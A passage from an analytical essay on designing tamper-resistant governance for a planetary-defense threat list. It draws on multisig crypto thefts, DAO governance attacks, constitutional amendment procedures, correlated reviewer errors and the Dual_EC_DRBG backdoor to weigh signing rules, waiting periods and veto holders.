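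An event that compromises only some members is easier to survive. Suppose the nine members use three brands of signing device, with three members on each. A flaw in one brand gives an adversary three signatures, too few to pass or block an amendment under the six-vote rule. If everyone used the same brand, the flaw would give the adversary all nine.

### Valid signatures on hidden changes

Cryptocurrency thefts are probably the best evidence on how multi-party keys fail, because the rewards are large and the attackers are skilled. On April 1, 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. Any two of the five members of Drift's Security Council could change its rules. The company said that the attack exploited no flaw in its code and that it had no evidence of stolen recovery phrases, the backup passwords for wallets (The Hacker News, 2026).

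The attackers instead got two members to sign approvals for changes the members did not understand. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), a security company's reconstruction, found that the attackers used a Solana feature that keeps a signed approval valid indefinitely. The feature has legitimate uses, such as signing on a computer that is kept offline. Ordinary Solana approvals expire after roughly 90 seconds, according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, but this feature let the attackers collect approvals and use them later.

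After using the two approvals to take control, the attackers made Drift accept their own nearly worthless token as collateral for loans, inflated its price, and relaxed the limits on withdrawals. They then borrowed real assets against the token and withdrew them in about 12 minutes, because Drift had set no delay on rule changes. This closely resembles an attack on a threat list, because the exchange's software kept working correctly while enforcing rules the attackers had written.

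A two-of-five rule is weak even if each member's capture is independent of the others. An adversary with a 10% chance of capturing each member gets at least two 8.1% of the time and at least four 0.05% of the time. But the captures at Drift were probably not independent. According to BlockSec, a planned change to the council on March 27 canceled the approvals the attackers had already collected, and by March 30 they appeared to have two again.

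Drift's own investigation, summarized in The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’*, found that the attackers posed as a trading firm and first approached the company's staff at a conference about six months before the attack. They met staff in person in several countries and deposited $1 million of their own money. One contributor may have copied an infected code repository from the firm, and another may have installed a malicious app. So it isn't clear whether the attackers misled the two signers with a plausible request, tampered with their devices or did both. The security company Mandiant later attributed the attack to a North Korean group, according to SOLANA·HUB's *Drift posts recovery update*.

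Garcia (2026), writing in Fortune, ranked the theft among the worst since the one at Bybit, an exchange that lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025. The Bybit theft is an even clearer case of common-cause failure. The signers all viewed and approved transactions through the same web-based software, which the attackers had tampered with. Each signer saw a routine transfer but signed a change that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Asking more people to sign through the same software would have added little protection.

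In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The attack began with a fake job offer to a software engineer, whose infected device led the attackers to two other devices, according to Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*. They eventually reached a service that signs payments. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, points out that Binance's own systems signed what the attackers had written, without anyone stealing its keys. Exchanges automate such signing because customers want their money quickly. A member of a threat-list body who lets a computer sign automatically, even for routine amendments, has in effect given the vote to whoever controls that computer.

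These cases suggest some rules for the nine members. Each should read the amendment on a device that does nothing else, with software from a different supplier than the other members use. The device should display every difference between the old list and the new one, so that members don't have to rely on the petitioner's summary. Approvals should expire within days, so that an adversary cannot collect six over several years. A member may still misunderstand an exemption written in technical language, even when the device displays it correctly.

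### Lost keys and unreachable holders

A member who loses a key blocks amendments as effectively as one who has taken a bribe. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, had to void its 2025 election after one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part of the key needed to count the votes, as Schneier reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Three trustees each held a part, and the system required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

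NDTV reported that the association now requires two of three keys. If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key, this reduces the risk of a lockout from 14% to 0.7%. But two trustees can now collude without the third.

An association can rerun an election, but a shield that accepts only signed amendments may be impossible to recover if too many keys are lost. Under the six-of-nine rule, four lost keys would freeze the list permanently. If each key has a 2% chance of being lost in any year and nobody replaces it, the chance that at least four are gone after 20 years is about 35%. If all nine signatures were required, one lost key would freeze the list, and the chance of that over the same period is 97%. Members could keep backups, but each backup gives thieves a second copy to look for. A safer method would be for every member to sign a harmless test message each month, so that the others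 could replace a missing key while they still had six.

Members with working keys may also be unable to use them in time. Tor's nine authorities must agree on a new list every hour, using a procedure that assumes their messages arrive promptly. *Five Minutes of DDoS Brings down Tor* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can exploit this by flooding authorities with internet traffic for five minutes. Tor's software will not rely on an old list for long, so the expiry dates that protect users from a freeze attack also let an attacker shut the network down by blocking new lists. This is another reason for a shield to keep enforcing an expired list.

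A valid list needs signatures from five of the nine authorities, so an attacker has to silence five of them to block a list. Under the shield's six-vote rule, silencing four members would be enough. Flooding their connections would be much cheaper than bribing them, and an adversary might need to keep it up for only the 90 minutes in Kurzweil's estimate. The members would need several independent ways to send their signatures, including some that do not use the internet.

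The procedure for combining signatures can also have flaws. Luo, Bhat and colleagues (2025) found in *Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol* that Tor's procedure allowed equivocation, in which a dishonest authority sends different information to different authorities. The procedure was supposed to remain secure even if an attacker compromised a minority of the authorities. Requiring five signatures therefore protected users less than it appeared to.

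### Replacing keys and signature schemes

Keys need a replacement procedure because members lose them or retire, thieves steal them, and mathematicians find weaknesses in the signature schemes. The Update Framework replaces keys through its root role. A new root document must have enough signatures from the old root keys and enough from the new ones, so the current holders authorize their successors and the successors prove that their keys work. A computer that has been offline for years can follow the chain of root documents to the current one.

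An adversary who obtained enough root keys could also use this procedure to replace all the honest holders and lock them out permanently. The procedure still has to be ready before an attack begins. Greig reports that Binance lost valuable time because it had to work out during the theft how to revoke access.

A break in the signature scheme is the most complete common-cause failure, because it would let an attacker forge all nine signatures without targeting any member. Schemes usually weaken gradually before they break. RSA, an old and widely used scheme, is secure only as long as nobody can factor a large number in the public key. In February 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, a test number 829 bits long, and cryptographers consider 1024-bit keys too weak to rely on. US government standards ruled out keys that short for new signatures after 2013, so organizations have had more than a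 decade to replace them. But a planetary defense might include machines much older than that, in orbit or on the seabed, and a scheme built into their hardware could be very difficult to replace.

The members have to replace an aging signature scheme before anyone breaks it. Once it is broken, an attacker could forge a replacement order that the machines could not tell from a real one. Large quantum computers, for example, would break both RSA and the Schnorr signatures described above. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST published signature schemes meant to resist them.

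The founders could gain some time by requiring every member to sign under two schemes based on unrelated mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. But each member would have two keys to look after, and the body would lose the vote of any member who lost either one.

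## Waiting periods and the power to cancel

An amendment can carry six genuine signatures and still be a bad one, because the members who signed it may have taken bribes or misread a technical exemption. If the shield's machines install the new list at once, nobody has time to object. The Drift exchange had no delay on rule changes, so thieves could rewrite the rules and empty it within minutes. A *waiting period* is a fixed delay between when a change is approved and when it takes effect. A *veto holder* is a party that can cancel an approved change during that delay but cannot make changes itself.

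On blockchains, a delay is usually meant to let people leave. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) recommends at least 30 days, so that users who dislike a change can withdraw their money under the old rules. *An Architecture for Decentralised Deployment and Operation of Blockchain Applications* (2026) gives the broader purpose of letting users react and prepare. Nobody can withdraw from a planetary defense, but people could still prepare. If the nine members exempted a pathogen, for example, hospitals could use the wait to stockpile vaccines.

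Adversaries can also use a waiting period to prepare. If the members announce that a device will join the list in 30 days, its owner has 30 days to use it. The main reason for a delay therefore has to be that it gives someone the chance to find a bad amendment and cancel it.

### How long to wait

A simple model shows what the best delay depends on. It is only an illustration, because nobody could measure its inputs for a real threat list. Suppose an approved amendment is hostile with probability q and would do damage L. People who examine it detect the hostility at a constant daily rate λ, so the chance that they have still missed it after D days is e^(−λD). If they detect it in time, someone cancels it. If the amendment is sound, each day of delay costs h. The expected cost of a delay of D days is then

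$$C(D) = qLe^{-\lambda D} + (1-q)hD$$

Each extra day reduces the first term and increases the second. The best delay is the point at which the two effects balance:

$$q\lambda L e^{-\lambda D} = (1-q)h \quad\Rightarrow\quad D^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{q\lambda L}{(1-q)h}$$

If the quantity inside the logarithm is below 1, the best delay is zero.

Suppose one amendment in a hundred is hostile, and it would do as much damage as delaying a sound amendment for 1,000 days. With q = 0.01, L = 1,000, h = 1 and λ = 0.5, which means that detection takes two days on average, the best delay is about 3.2 days. By then, the examiners will have caught about 80% of hostile amendments, and the expected cost will have fallen from 10 to 5.2. Other values of λ and h give different delays:

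| Daily detection rate (λ) | Daily cost of delay (h) | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | None |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.4 hours |
| 0.25 | 1 | 3.7 days |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.2 days |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 days |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 7.8 days |
| 0.5 | 5 | 29 minutes |

The members should wait longer when delay does little harm. Fast examiners need little time, and very slow ones would catch so few hostile amendments per day that waiting for them isn't worth the delay. A list that nobody examines closely is still in danger, but it needs better examiners rather than a longer wait.

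If flaws are detected quickly, higher stakes lengthen the best delay only slightly. When λ is 0.5, making the damage ten times as large adds 4.6 days. But if the damage is 1,000,000 and detection takes 100 days on average, the best delay is about 15 months. Very long delays therefore make most sense for amendments that could be catastrophic and whose flaws are hard to find.

The model assumes that detection always leads to cancellation. If it does so only with probability v, vL replaces L in the formula for the best delay. In the original example, the best delay falls to 1.9 days when v is one half, and to zero when v is below about 0.2.

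The constant detection rate is probably the least realistic assumption. Examiners would find a crude exemption on the first day but might never find a subtle one, and an adversary would try to write a subtle one. On the other hand, the model leaves out deterrence. An adversary who expects someone to cancel the amendment may not spend the money to get it passed.

### Delays and vetoes in 48 organizations

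The best evidence on real waiting periods comes from decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups that govern blockchain software by voting, usually with tokens that anyone can buy. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 48 DAOs, chosen from those with the largest treasuries in May 2024.

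Half of the 48 vote on the blockchain itself, where software carries out whatever the voters approve. Nine of these 24 had no delay between approval and execution, and the other 15 waited one to three days. Eleven gave a particular party a veto. The other 24 vote elsewhere and mostly rely on a small group of key holders to carry out the result. The key holders don't need a formal veto, because they can stop a change by refusing to sign it.

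Delays also give people time to catch changes that are harmful by accident. An amendment may contain a programming error, or the market may move between the vote and the execution. Aave, a lending platform, canceled nine proposals after they had passed.

To see which rules stop attacks, Pahari and colleagues reexamined 28 incidents that Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) had collected in *SoK*. In ten of them, the attacker acquired enough tokens to try to win a vote. Five of these attacks failed, and in each of those five a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. One of the five successful attacks, on Yuan Finance, could also have been vetoed, but the veto holder did nothing.

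This evidence for vetoes is encouraging but thin, because it covers only ten attacks and organizations with a veto holder may also have been better run in other ways. Voters can sometimes defeat an attack without a veto. Feichtinger and colleagues describe one such case at Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned project. In November 2023, an attacker bought the project's tokens and proposed to take over its assets. One of the founders called for help, and voters narrowly rejected the proposal.

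A second attacker arrived within a week with more tokens, and the defenders lacked the votes to win again. But an earlier proposal of theirs, which would have locked the assets away forever, was due to take effect first. Neither side wanted that, so the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the outcome to luck and unorthodox proposals. Afterwards, the project handed control of its assets to a group of key holders.

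### Votes borrowed for a moment

A delay before a vote serves a different purpose from a delay after it. Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to hold a steady value, had only a delay before the vote in its emergency procedure. Once a proposal had waited 24 hours, a two-thirds majority could put it into effect immediately.

On April 17, 2022, an attacker used this procedure with a *flash loan*, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower cannot repay, the whole transaction is undone, so the lender needs no collateral. The attacker had submitted a proposal in advance and waited out the 24 hours. Then, in one transaction, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, converted it into voting power, approved the proposal, took Beanstalk's assets and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $76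 million.

The 24-hour wait helped reviewers little because they had almost nothing to examine. Wango, Pu and colleagues (2025) report in *Balancing Security and Liquidity* that the proposal pointed to an address where the attacker had not yet placed any code. Feichtinger and colleagues write that its description promised a donation to Ukraine. The attacker also held none of the borrowed votes during the wait, so nobody could see a majority forming.

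A day's delay after the vote would have exposed both the code and the size of the majority, though someone would still have needed the power to cancel. Many DAOs now prevent this attack by counting only tokens that voters held before voting began. The nine members could not borrow votes in this way, but a state could support a stranger's amendment for an hour in return for a favor. If the amendment takes effect within that hour, the state has no chance to reconsider.

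A waiting period after approval can fail in the same way if the approved text can still change. In May 2023, voters at Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, approved a proposal that closely resembled an earlier, harmless one but contained a function that let its author destroy the approved code and replace it. The author did so after the vote and took control.

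The members' signatures would prevent such a swap on a threat list. But an entry might exempt "organisms in the catalogue of approved vaccines", and whoever maintains that catalogue could add a weapon to it a year later. The signed list should therefore include the catalogue itself, or at least a digital fingerprint of it, so that any change to the catalogue requires its own vote and waiting period.

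The delay must also cover every route to a change. UPCX, a payment platform, had a delay on withdrawals and a seven-day wait for proposals, but its administrators could replace the software immediately. In April 2025, according to Wango and colleagues, an attacker who had broken into one administrator's wallet used that power to remove the withdrawal delay and took about $70 million.

### Compound's third vote

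The lending platform Compound did have a delay after approval, apparently of two days, but nobody had the power to cancel. In May 2024, a large investor known as Humpy proposed moving 92,000 of its tokens to a wallet that Humpy's group controlled. Pahari and colleagues reconstructed that vote and the two that followed:

| Vote | Tokens requested | Votes in favor | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
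| May 2024 | 92,000 | 95,865 | 710,978 |
| Mid-July 2024 | 92,000 | 118,530 | 578,664 |
| Late July 2024 | 499,000 | 682,191 | 633,636 |

The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* reported that voting on the third proposal, worth about $24 million, ran from a Thursday night to a Sunday. More than 82% of the votes in favor arrived in the last 34 minutes. Until then, the proposal had about 118,600 votes, almost exactly the losing total from earlier in the month, so opponents had good reason to think it was failing again.

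Humpy's side had spent four months accumulating tokens in 29 addresses, mostly through four exchanges, and Humpy borrowed another 118,000 from Compound itself. Critics on Compound's forum had noticed the buildup but guessed the group held about 325,000 tokens, less than half the real number. Pahari and colleagues think the failure of the earlier proposals made voters complacent. The vote totals partly support this. The 710,978 votes cast against the first proposal would have been enough to defeat the third, although opposition was higher in the third vote than in the second.

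Compound's voters had detected the threat and had time to act, but they could not cancel the result. In the model's terms, λ was high and v was close to zero. The delay still gave them useful time to bargain. Compound's defenders proposed handing control of its software to a group of key holders, and the two sides then agreed to withdraw both proposals. In exchange, Compound would develop a scheme to pay token holders a share of its profits. In August, its voters voted 1,398,783 to none to create a veto holder.

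Humpy's group had followed the rules, and some people would call what it did a shareholder takeover. A veto holder would have overruled a majority of the votes cast by canceling the proposal. At Venus, another lending platform, the veto holder canceled a proposal to take control of the treasury even though most of the votes supported it.

Some DAOs deal with last-minute votes more directly. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches the minimum turnout late. On the last day of voting, Lido allows only votes against a proposal. Both rules stop an attacker from winning by surprise, and neither gives anyone a veto. Either could help a threat-list body whose members vote over several days. They don't help against an attacker who has enough votes to win openly.

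### When nobody is watching

At the exchange Synthetify, the attacker first tested whether anyone was paying attention to the DAO, which had been inactive since December 2022. Over two months in 2023, the attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals, each open for a week, and nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then hid an instruction to withdraw the DAO's funds in another proposal, which passed without opposition. A month's delay would probably have made no difference.

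Giving everyone the power to cancel does not solve this problem. During the first attack on Indexed Finance, the attacker sold the tokens before voting ended. The project's rules then allowed anyone to cancel the proposal, but nobody did. At Yuan Finance, a single party was responsible for canceling proposals and still missed the attack.

A threat-list body might receive hundreds of technical requests a year, most of them honest, and an adversary could add more to tire out the reviewers. The founders could test whether the veto holder was paying attention by occasionally submitting a harmful amendment that was guaranteed never to take effect. If the veto holder let it through, the founders would know that the delay was giving little protection. The results would also give a rough estimate of λ, at least for the kinds of tricks the founders had thought of.

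### Waiting for an election

Constitutions use much longer delays than DAOs, and some change who votes on the amendment during the wait. Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, must adopt a constitutional amendment twice in identical wording, with an election in between. The Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision* explains that this leaves time to reflect and consider the consequences. The election also gives the electorate something like a veto, since voters can replace the members who supported the first decision.

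ConstitutionNet notes that a simple majority has been enough at both votes on an amendment. *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards* (Teige, 2026) reports that the Riksdag voted 284 to 61 in November 2026 to make the procedure stricter. From April 2027, at least half of all members must support an amendment at the first vote and two-thirds at the second.

The benefit of a second vote by the nine-member body depends on who casts it. If an adversary has a one-in-ten chance of capturing each member, a harmful amendment has a 0.0064% chance of passing one vote under the six-vote rule. If nine new members also had to approve it, and the adversary had to capture them separately, the chance would fall to about one in 240 million. The chance that a needed addition fails would only double, from 0.83% to 1.7%. If the same captured members vote again, the second vote only adds delay. With nine-year terms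 and one seat changing each year, replacing even a majority of the body would take five years.

Sweden's recent amendments show how much the wait can depend on when an election falls. One allows the state to restrict associations that engage in serious crime for profit. It resembles a strengthening amendment because it widens what the state may act against. The Riksdag first adopted it on May 20, 2026, and again on November 11, after the September election (Riksdag, *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association*, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027, a little over seven months after the first vote. If the first vote had come just after an election, the wait could have been about four years.

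The Riksdag also gave final approval that day to amendments that let it grant the government special powers in a severe peacetime crisis. It had first adopted them the previous December. If such a crisis had struck in the meantime, the government would have had to manage without those powers, even though parliament had already agreed that the government might need them.

An election can also stop a reform that the country turns out to need. Belgium's parliament took the first step toward constitutional reforms in 1965, hoping to ease tensions between Dutch and French speakers. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* recounts that the governing coalition then lost its two-thirds majority, and the Liberals, who opposed the reforms, replaced the Socialists in government. No second vote took place. The language dispute flared up in 1968 and forced another election. The reforms passed in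 December 1970.

Politicians have found ways to weaken double votes. Luxembourg's parliament had to declare before an election which articles it wanted to revise. Its members began declaring long lists of articles before every election, whether or not they planned to change them, so the next parliament could amend almost anything. In 2003, Luxembourg stopped requiring an election. It now requires two votes at least three months apart, and a referendum can replace the second vote. Sweden avoids empty declarations by requiring identical wording in both votes.

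The order of the votes also matters. In Greece, two successive parliaments must approve a revision, one by three-fifths and the other by a simple majority, in either order. A governing party that expects to win the next election can seek the three-fifths majority first, and then needs only a simple majority to settle the details. If it expects to lose, it can leave the three-fifths vote to the next parliament. A threat-list body would do better to put the vote that needs the larger majority last, as Sweden now does, because the examiners will have had time to report their findings by then.

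Finland has a similar two-step procedure but lets its parliament skip the election. Five-sixths of the votes cast are enough to declare an amendment urgent, and two-thirds can then adopt it immediately. If all 200 members vote, 34 can force the wait, but defeating the amendment takes 67. For the nine members, five-sixths would mean eight votes, so two captured members could force a delay.

The Finnish rule treats broad agreement as a sign that a change is safe to hurry. That is reasonable if the main worry is a narrow majority exploiting a temporary advantage, but less reassuring if the worry is bribery. In the models by Groseclose and Snyder and by Dal Bó, buyers often find it cheapest to win by a very large margin. A veto holder should therefore look harder at an urgent exemption if it has an eight-vote majority. Additions needed against fast-spreading replicators should be treated differently,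 because even a short delay would defeat their purpose.

### The veto holder as a target

A veto holder gives an adversary one more party to corrupt. An adversary who has bought an exemption needs the veto holder to let it stand, while one whose device is not yet on the list needs the veto holder to cancel its addition. Feichtinger and colleagues warn of the second danger in DAOs, where a veto holder, which they call a *guardian*, can end up letting only the decisions it likes take effect.

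The nine-member example shows when this risk is worth taking. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a common-cause failure that compromises all nine members but does not reach the veto holders. Each member and each veto holder also has a separate 10% chance of capture. Honest veto holders always recognize a harmful amendment and never cancel a sound one:

| Arrangement | Harmful weakening passes | Needed strengthening fails |
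|---|---|---|
| Six votes, no veto | 1.01% | 1.8% |
| Seven votes, no veto | 1.00% | 6.2% |
| Six votes, one veto holder | 0.10% | 11.6% |
| Six votes, three veto holders, two needed to cancel | 0.03% | 4.6% |

As before, a seventh vote barely helps against a common-cause failure. A single veto holder makes a harmful amendment ten times less likely to pass, but makes blockades more than six times as common. The three-person council does better on both counts because an adversary has to capture two of its members to silence or misuse it.

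These figures depend on the veto holders being separate from the members. If both groups use the same software, one flaw can compromise everyone, and the council adds almost no protection. The figures also depend on the veto holders always paying attention, which Yuan Finance's veto holder did not do.

A council also takes longer to act than one person. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) studied 52 emergency interventions on blockchains, mostly attempts to stop thefts. Fixed groups of key holders typically contained the problem in about 30 minutes. Appointed committees took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes by the whole membership took days or weeks. The committees had a higher success rate than the key holders (54% against 38%), though only nine cases involved committees. For a waiting period of several days, the difference between 30 and 90 minutes hardly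 matters. But if canceling required a full vote, a three-day wait could easily run out before the vote was finished.

Elem and Talmon also argue that people trust a system less when a few insiders hold a veto, even if they never use it. For a planetary defense, that distrust might lead states to refuse to join, or to argue for years over who should sit on the council.

The founders also have to decide whether a veto holder's silence counts as refusal or consent. On the Cardano blockchain, some changes need a committee's approval, and if the committee has to be replaced, those changes are blocked until voters elect a new one, according to *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026). An adversary could block them indefinitely by keeping the seats empty. If silence means consent, as it did at Yuan Finance, an absent veto holder can't block any change, even a harmful one. For a threat list, silence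 could mean refusal for amendments that weaken the list and consent for those that strengthen it. An empty council would then leave the list at least as strong as before, but it would also leave harmless devices banned.

Another way to limit the power is to let it expire. Balancer, an exchange, let its operators pause a pool of money only for a fixed period after the pool was created, so that users could eventually rely on nobody interfering. When an attacker exploited a flaw in November 2025, the operators could pause the newer pools, but the period had run out for some older ones, and the attacker drained them. Threats to a planetary defense would not stop after a trial period either, so it makes more sense to let the veto holder's term expire, with a successor ready, than to end the veto itself.

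Feichtinger and colleagues suggest making vetoes expensive to discourage misuse. This might deter petty obstruction, but a state with a weapon to protect would pay. If the number of vetoes per year were limited instead, an adversary could submit decoy amendments until the council had used all its vetoes.

A veto that only postpones a decision may be safer. The council could publish its reasons and send an amendment back for a second vote a year later, after one of the nine seats had changed hands. A captured council could delay a needed addition but not block it permanently. The members could not use the second vote to rush through a bought exemption, but the exemption would pass if the adversary still controlled six of the nine members after a year.

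## Independent and diverse reviewers

A veto council can cancel a harmful amendment only if it knows that the amendment is harmful. For this it depends on the reviewers (scientists, officials or machines) who examine each proposed change to the threat list. Nine reviewers who trained in the same field and rely on the same database may catch few more bad amendments than one would, because a flaw that escapes one of them will probably escape the others too.

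### The jury theorem and its condition

The classic argument for having many reviewers is the *Condorcet jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that an odd number n of reviewers vote on whether an amendment is harmful, and that each is right with probability a. If they err independently, the majority is right with probability

$$P_{\text{majority}} = \sum_{i=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{i} a^{i} (1-a)^{n-i}$$

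When a is above one half, this probability rises toward certainty as the panel grows. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, a panel of three is right 78% of the time, a panel of nine 90% and a panel of twenty-five 98%. When a is below one half, a larger panel does worse. Nine reviewers who are each right 40% of the time reach the right verdict only 27% of the time. An adversary who drafts an exemption to look harmless is trying to push a below one half.

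Independence means that one reviewer's mistake about an amendment reveals nothing about whether another reviewer made a mistake too. Real reviewers seldom meet this condition. Let ρ be the average correlation between two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always err together. If each reviewer's error has variance σ², the average of n reviewers has variance

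$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The average of m independent reviewers would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of reviewers, the number of independent ones who would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 1.8. However many reviewers the founders add, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ:

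| Correlation of errors | 3 reviewers | 9 reviewers | 100 reviewers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

Three reviewers with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than a hundred with a correlation of 0.5.

The effective number doesn't measure how often most of the panel will fail at once, which matters more for a threat list. Suppose each of the nine members has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful exemption for a sound one. If they err independently, six or more make the mistake 0.0064% of the time. Now suppose that half the time all nine rely on one source and reach the same verdict, and otherwise they judge independently. The correlation between any two members' errors is then 0.5, and the exemption gets its six votes 5% of the time, nearly 800 times as often. The effect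 is the same as a common-cause failure of the members' keys, even though nobody has bribed or hacked them.

### Programs that failed together

Separate work doesn't guarantee independent errors. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this on a small version of a planetary defense's task. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority result, so that one team's bug would be outvoted. For the experiment, students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple antimissile system. Each program used radar data to determine whether an object was a threat that called for an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project.

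The programs then ran on a million random test cases. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together in about 126 cases, but this happened in 1,255. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, including programs written at different universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. The programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of the shared mistakes. One explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, so people who never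 meet make mistakes on the same parts.

Supporters of the voting method criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper did not claim that voting is useless. Since no more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed together, a majority vote of all 27 would have been right in every case. The danger is in relying on a reliability estimate that assumes failures are independent.

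The test cases were also random, so they were easier than the ones an adversary would choose. Joint failures occurred in about one case in 800. Someone who wanted to get a weapon past a threat list would look for cases that several reviewers would miss together and write the exemption to fit them.

### Diversity and ability

If reviewers with similar training share blind spots, founders might do better to choose reviewers who think differently, even if some are less able. The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known argument for this in 2004. In their simulation, problem solvers searched a circle of positions for the one with the highest value. Each solver had a short list of step sizes and stopped when none of them led to a higher value. In a team, the next solver continued from where the last one had stopped. Teams of randomly chosen solvers usually did better than teams of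 the best individual solvers, because the best solvers used similar steps and got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem that, under certain conditions, a random team drawn from a large enough pool will outperform a team of the best individual solvers. In 2014, the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the published theorem needed an extra assumption, and argued that the repaired version was trivial. The pool in the theorem is so large that it contains many copies of every type of solver. The team of the best then consists of identical copies of one solver, so it is unsurprising that it loses to a random team, which almost certainly includes every type needed to reach the best position.

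Thompson's criticism of the theorem seems right. The founders can't use the theorem to decide whether to replace an expert virologist with an average economist. The simulation illustrates a real possibility, but its result depends on how its designers set up the problem.

Panels of AI models offer more direct evidence, because researchers can measure every member's errors. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, searched for the best panels of five and seven language models on four sets of classification questions. They started with the most accurate models and replaced at most two, removing models that ranked in the top six individually and adding ones that ranked 15th or lower. Accuracy rose every time, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, so a weaker but different reviewer can improve a strong panel. The gains were small, though, and the researchers could find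 the right swaps only because they already had the correct answers.

Hong and Page's solvers also all agreed on which solutions were better. Reviewers of a threat list could differ in what they know, what they want, or both. Differences in knowledge help them find flaws, but if their aims differ, the list becomes harder to amend, as in Tsebelis's model. A virologist, an engineer and a customs inspector who all want the defense to work are more useful than three virologists from rival governments.

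### Outside reviewers who had no power

Independent, competent reviewers can be right and still fail to stop a bad amendment. This happened with Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm that generates the random numbers encryption software uses as keys. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied it, and the standards agency NIST included it in a published standard.

The algorithm uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on a type of curve whose points mathematicians can add and multiply. It also keeps a secret number s. In each round it calculates sQ, drops 16 bits and outputs the rest as random data. It then calculates sP to get the next secret number. Suppose that someone knows a number e for which P = eQ. Then

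$$sP = s(eQ) = e(sQ)$$

This person can take the output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and multiply each result by e. One of the answers is the next secret number, and they can use a little more output to identify it. From then on, they can predict every "random" number. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, 32 bytes of output are enough to do this. Calculating e from P and Q is not feasible, but whoever created the constants could have chosen e first.

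Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented the attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. In their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, they pointed out that the standard did not explain where Q came from. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier spread the warning in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* NIST later acknowledged that somebody had first raised the problem before then, in a meeting of X9, the committee drafting a parallel standard.

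NIST's only concession was an optional method for generating new constants. Products still had to include the original constants to pass NIST's validation program, and more than 50 validated products eventually included the algorithm. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), an outside review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, reports that NIST didn't go further because the Defense Department was already using the algorithm and NIST's staff thought a back door unlikely. The staff should instead have asked whether a standard should include an algorithm that could have a back door.

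In 2013, six years after the public warning, news reports based on Edward Snowden's leaks suggested that the NSA had built the back door deliberately. NIST then told people to stop using the algorithm and removed it from the draft of the revised standard (NIST, 2014).

In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015), NIST's John Kelsey frankly described the failure. NIST had relied on the NSA for expertise in this kind of mathematics. The small group of editors ignored or played down outside comments, and one of them championed the algorithm. More reviewers of the same kind would not have helped, because they too would have taken their questions to the NSA.

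NIST changed several of its procedures afterwards, and finalized the new process in March 2016. It now names every coauthor of a standard, whereas it had sometimes mentioned NSA authors only in the acknowledgments. It publishes the comments it receives, answers each one publicly, and considers algorithms from the NSA only after they have had public analysis. It also planned to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself. Kelsey thought most of these changes would not prevent a repeat without a different culture and more independent expertise. None of the changes he listed gave outside cryptographers the power to stop a standard.

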